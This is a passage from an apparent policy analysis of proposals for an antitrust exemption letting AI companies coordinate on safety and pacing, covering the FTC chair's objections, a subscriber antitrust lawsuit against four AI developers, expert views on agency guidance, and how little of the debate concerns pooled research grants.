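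FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later with what he called his personal opinion, without naming Anthropic. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation can keep out new competitors that can't afford to comply, and an exemption would then let the remaining companies agree on how hard to compete.

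Ferguson's argument is strongest against a permanent exemption for a few large companies. It is weaker against the Schiff and Banks bill, which contains no new safety regulations and would let smaller developers use the exemption too. But equal access would not remove the concern, because a small developer trying to catch up has little to gain from a delay that its larger rivals propose.

Other officials were just as unreceptive. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from competitors. Law360 reported that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which sounds considerably wider than the waiver Amodei described.

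President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, but for nearly the opposite reason. He asked why AI leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. The same rules are unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and secure their dominance, so the administration's objections are hard to reconcile.

Opponents of corporate concentration also criticized the request for an exemption. In October, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They still offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their position is compatible with believing that AI is dangerous, since someone who thinks the danger is severe has more reason to ask why the companies themselves should decide how to limit it.

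### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

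The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. Their main evidence is the leaders' public exchange on 12 September. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

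The subscribers may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough for such a case to proceed. The July statement was a request for government action, and companies may generally lobby the government together. But Altman's comment about not waiting for an exemption could help the subscribers argue that the companies meant to act. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which means estimating how good their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement.

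The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December. The lawsuit gives the fear of private claims some basis, since it came within a week of a public discussion. But it is about an alleged slowdown, and it names SpaceXAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, while leaving out three companies that are. No similar lawsuit appears to have challenged the AI Safety Fund in the three years since its launch.

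### Guidance as an alternative

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Of the seven experts it quoted, six rejected an exemption, and the seventh would accept either an exemption or official guidance. Five saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies.

The experts were anonymous, so readers can't check whether any of them advise AI companies. Seven quoted answers are also a poor measure of opinion among antitrust lawyers. The experts' reasons are more useful than the count. One thought that companies could address safety through a standards body under existing law, but admitted that the lack of an exemption might discourage some beneficial cooperation. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that developers had shown that their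 own incentives did not lead them to prevent serious risks.

The experts and the Law Reform Institute disagree mainly about whether guidance would be enough. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can change it when the technology changes, whereas a law might soon be out of date. The Law Reform Institute considers guidance a good first step but wants a law as well, because guidance would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims. Guidance would probably be enough for an exchange of warnings about jailbreaks, where the legal risk is fairly low. Companies would want a law to cover an agreed delay, but most of the experts opposed giving them one.

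### Where research grants come in

Almost none of the dispute is about paying for research.

| Participant | Main subject | Pooled research money |
|---|---|---|
| Meserole | Identifying and countering distillation | Mentioned as something the Forum already does |
| Schiff and Banks bill | Sharing information and assistance, and agreed delays | Covered, if at all, by "other resources" |
| Law Reform Institute | Urgent warnings, distillation and agreed delays | No specific proposal |
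| Amodei | Safety talks and a slower pace | None reported |
| Ferguson | An exemption combined with new regulation | None reported |
| Subscribers' lawsuit | An alleged agreement to slow down | None reported |
| Chamber of Commerce panel | Slower or coordinated releases | None in the question |

Felstead's 2025 paper is a partial exception. It lists pooling resources, along with joint testing and information sharing, among the kinds of cooperation that antitrust risk may deter. When Google endorsed the bill, it said that clear rules would help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks. This came close to the subject, because developing a benchmark is research that companies could fund jointly.

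The argument about speed is also weak for grants. A company may have only hours to warn a rival about an attack, but the AI Safety Fund issued its first open calls thirteen months after its launch. If its donors had been worried about antitrust law, they would have had time to ask the Justice Department about the plan before choosing any projects.

An exemption could still help research indirectly by making it easier for companies to pool data. A university team studying how people misuse AI would learn more from the records of six companies than from one, particularly if people move to another service when one blocks them. The companies might worry about combining those records, which could reveal much about their customers and products. The bill's protection for shared information would apply more clearly to such a project than to a financial contribution, as long as the team and the companies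 used the records only for security.
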